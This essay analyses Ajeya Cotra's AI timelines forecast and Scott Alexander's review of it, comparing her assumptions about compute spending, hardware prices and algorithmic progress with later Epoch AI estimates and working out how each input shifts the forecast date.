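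### The 2022 revision

Spending and hardware had little to do with Cotra's new date. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine learning research would be enough, because the systems this research produced could then automate science. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* explains that a model with this narrower job could be smaller and could learn mostly from short tasks, so training it would take less compute. Cotra wrote that the period over which her probability rose from 10% to 60% also narrowed, from about 2032–2064 to 2026–2050.

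Cotra mentioned spending mainly as a reason for caution. In the comments on the update, she explained that developers could raise spending quickly because they had started from a low level. She added that if transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep raising spending as quickly. That is more conservative than her 2020 spreadsheet, in which a single run costs $10 billion by about 2032 and $100 billion by 2038.

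### Growth in each input

For his review, Alexander relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who had updated a model by Tom Davidson with newer data from Epoch AI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* introduces Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research. The comparison uses effective compute, the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

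| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Crox's figures from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.41-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Physical training compute | 1.87-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | about 12-fold |

Crox acknowledged that his spending and price figures don't quite multiply to his figure for physical compute. Alexander uses slightly lower totals of 3.6-fold for physical compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms, or 10.7-fold together. He concludes that Cotra was "pretty close" on spending and price, didn't account for training runs getting longer, and was badly wrong about algorithms.

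He also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That looks like a slip, since 3.6 is his figure for the actual growth of physical compute. Cotra's inputs multiply to 2.4, and Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model.

With that corrected, the growth rates fit Alexander's conclusion less well. Cotra's effective compute grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude per year and Alexander's by 1.03. Algorithms account for 0.36 of the gap and physical compute for 0.29, or 44%. On these numbers, spending and price together made up a large part of the error in growth.

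### Whether the spending input was right

Much of that apparent error comes from comparing different years. The 1.41-fold rate, a doubling every two years, starts only in 2025. Before then, Cotra's figures imply that spending would grow fourfold a year and training compute 5.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the actual growth of training compute since 2020 at 4.8-fold a year. Her spending forecast for 2025 was also about right, since the largest known run probably cost somewhat less than the $1 billion she forecast.

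The report's forecast of 1.41-fold annual growth in spending after 2025 has been too low so far. Epoch AI currently estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, and the compute budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic are growing three- to fourfold. Little of this evidence concerns individual runs since 2025, so the size of the error is uncertain, but the sudden slowdown the report forecast has not happened. Alexander's "pretty close" fairly describes the spending level but not the later growth rate.

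Cotra's spending input already accounts for run length. It is the cost of using the chips for one run, so a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips counts as twice as expensive, and adding a separate factor for run length would double-count it. Alexander defines spending as money for chips and data centres, so his definition does need that factor. The two definitions agree if hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year and run length 1.4-fold, because their product is the 3.5-fold growth in cost.

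Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer. If they did, and hardware spending kept growing at the same rate, the cost of a run would grow 2.5-fold a year, still much faster than Cotra assumed.

Utilization, which Cotra held constant at about a third, probably contributed little to the late forecast. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, and among them utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would explain roughly 7% of the growth in training compute.

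### Ten years of compounding

Small differences in yearly growth become large ones over a decade. The next table uses the latest estimates for spending and price, and Alexander's estimate for algorithms.

| Input | Cotra's growth over ten years | Growth at the recent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (1.41 or 3.5 a year) | 32-fold | 276,000-fold | 8,600 |
| FLOP per dollar (1.32 or 1.49 a year) | 16-fold | 54-fold | 3.4 |
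| Algorithms (1.3 or 3 a year) | 14-fold | 59,000-fold | 4,300 |

Spending has the largest ratio, but it cannot grow that much. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost $276 trillion in 2035, more than the world produces in a year. Under Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, the run can cost at most about $350 billion in 2035. That is 11 times the $32 billion on her own path, so the ceiling reduces the error from 8,600-fold to 11-fold.

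The error in algorithms has no similar limit until researchers run out of improvements. The error in hardware prices is modest after ten years but keeps growing.

### From growth rates to dates

If spending grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach the ceiling around the end of 2029 instead of in 2042. This would raise the probability of transformative AI in the 2030s but barely change a median in the 2050s, because spending would have reached the ceiling by then in either case.

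A simplified calculation makes it possible to compare the inputs. Take 2052 as the median. Between 2025 and then, Cotra's spending and price inputs multiply affordable compute by about 10^6.0. Algorithms that improve 1.3-fold a year from 2020 add another factor of 10^3.6. The question is when other growth rates would reach the same total, about 9.7 orders of magnitude. With all three inputs at their recent rates, and *t* as the number of years after 2025:

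2.42 + 0.013*t* + 0.173*t* + 0.477(*t* + 5) = 9.66, so *t* ≈ 7.3

The first two terms are the spending ceiling and its growth, the third is price, and the last is algorithms since 2020.

| Inputs changed to recent rates | Year the same effective compute is reached |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| Spending | 2052 |
| Price | 2047 |
| Spending and price | 2047 |
| Algorithms | 2035 |
| Algorithms and spending | 2033 |
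| All three | 2032 |

Changing all three inputs (spending, price and algorithmic progress) moves the forecast date by 20 years. Spending and price account for five of those years if they change first, and three if algorithmic progress changes first. Even three may be too many, since in the calculation someone spends about $300 billion on a single training run by the end of 2029. Alexander is therefore right that the algorithmic input caused most of the error in the date, but his comparison of growth rates does not show this, and the reason is the spending ceiling.

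These dates are useful for comparing inputs, but they are not new forecasts. Cotra's model also limited how far algorithms could improve, to about two orders of magnitude under her hypothesis based on a human lifetime. The 2035 date requires seven orders of magnitude of improvement, so putting the faster rate into her spreadsheet while keeping her limits will give a later date.

The threefold rate is also less certain than the hardware figures. Some critics think Epoch AI's method overstates algorithmic progress, and Crox used a 1.5-fold rate in his conservative scenario. At that rate, with Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the date is 2046. Spending and price would then account for a much larger share of a smaller total error.

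Cotra based her own figure mainly on one 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, or 1.68-fold progress a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress on a transformative model would be slower, since researchers could not optimize for it directly. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. In the simplified calculation, keeping the study's rate would have given an earlier date, 2042, so her adjustment delayed the date by about as many years as she later removed from her forecast in 2022.

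#### What Crox's update changed

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers were only part of the change. Crox started from a version that predicted full automation of the economy in 2040. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved this to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so he lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which by itself moved the date to 2032. Together, the changes gave late 2028, and he settled on roughly 2030 after considering slower scenarios.

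The lower requirement alone thus moved the date by eight years, and the faster growth moved it by about six. Cotra's 2022 revision also suggests that the requirement mattered more, because she mostly changed her view of what a transformative model would have to do. Better hardware and spending data would not have corrected that part of the forecast.

### Nostalgebraist's objection about computing prices

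Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing gets cheap enough, someone can eventually afford almost any amount of it, even enough to simulate evolution. In Nostalgebraist's figures, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% under Cotra's full hardware forecast. It fell to 52% if computing became only 864 times cheaper, and to 34% if it never became cheaper.

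Removing almost seven orders of magnitude of progress lowers the probability from 78% to 34%, or about six percentage points for each order of magnitude. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude. A defender of the report made this point and thought the uncertainty about training requirements was much more important. However, a 34% probability by 2100 puts the median after this century if hardware doesn't get cheaper, so the objection was correct about the date on Cotra's inputs.

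The hardware price trend matters much less if algorithms improve faster. With threefold algorithmic progress, the simplified calculation gives 2035 under Cotra's price trend and 2037 if FLOP per dollar never rises after 2025. This supports Alexander's reply that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much", but only if one accepts the high estimate of algorithmic progress.

Alexander also credits Nostalgebraist with a broader point that held up better, which is that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers. Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong numbers, and the algorithmic forecast was a secondary example of this. Answering the complaint requires direct evidence about the numbers the model depends on, such as engineering studies of how far hardware prices can fall and measurements of algorithmic progress on more than one kind of task.

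### Whether accurate inputs count in the forecast's favour

Alexander finds the forecast's history encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a date close to what people now expect. Someone replying to his review online disagreed, arguing that a forecast should be judged by its final answer and that Cotra's answer was bad.

The reply grants that rough estimates can work when every step is within about a factor of two. Errors in five such steps partly cancel, leaving a total error of less than fivefold. But a single wildly wrong step ruins the result, and the reply describes the anchors as such steps. Its main example is the evolution anchor, where nematodes do over 90% of the computation. The price and spending levels for 2025 were accurate enough for this kind of estimate, both within about a factor of two and a half, but the ten-year projection for algorithms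 was much too inaccurate.

Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the forecast date. He concedes that this may have been luck.

The reply also mentioned test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering a question, which Cotra's inputs do not cover. Developers have improved results by increasing it since about 2024, so a forecast of training compute could be accurate and still miss a source of progress. One participant estimated that test-time compute had added about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that using much more of it soon costs more than hiring people. Alexander thought the effect was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. If the two-year estimate is right, the effect is comparable to the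 combined effect of spending and price in the calculation above.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the inputs mattered less than they appear to. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date looked reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed and her other inputs were roughly correct. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update found several ways to make the forecast earlier besides raising the algorithmic rate. She had also adjusted the study's rate downward, which made the forecast about ten years later and shows that she had more freedom than Alexander allowed. None of this is evidence about her motives, and she had told readers that many of them would want to change the rate.

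The two sides accept different evidence. Alexander compares the inputs with later measurements and then considers the corrected model's prediction. By that standard, the hardware and spending forecasts did well up to 2025. He also claims that the corrected date is about right, but he judges it against current opinion, which could also be wrong. In the reply, only the date counts as evidence. The arrival of transformative AI, or its continued absence into the 2040s, would show whether the date was right. A correct date would not show whether the price and spending inputs were right, because errors in them could cancel out errors in the estimate of required compute.
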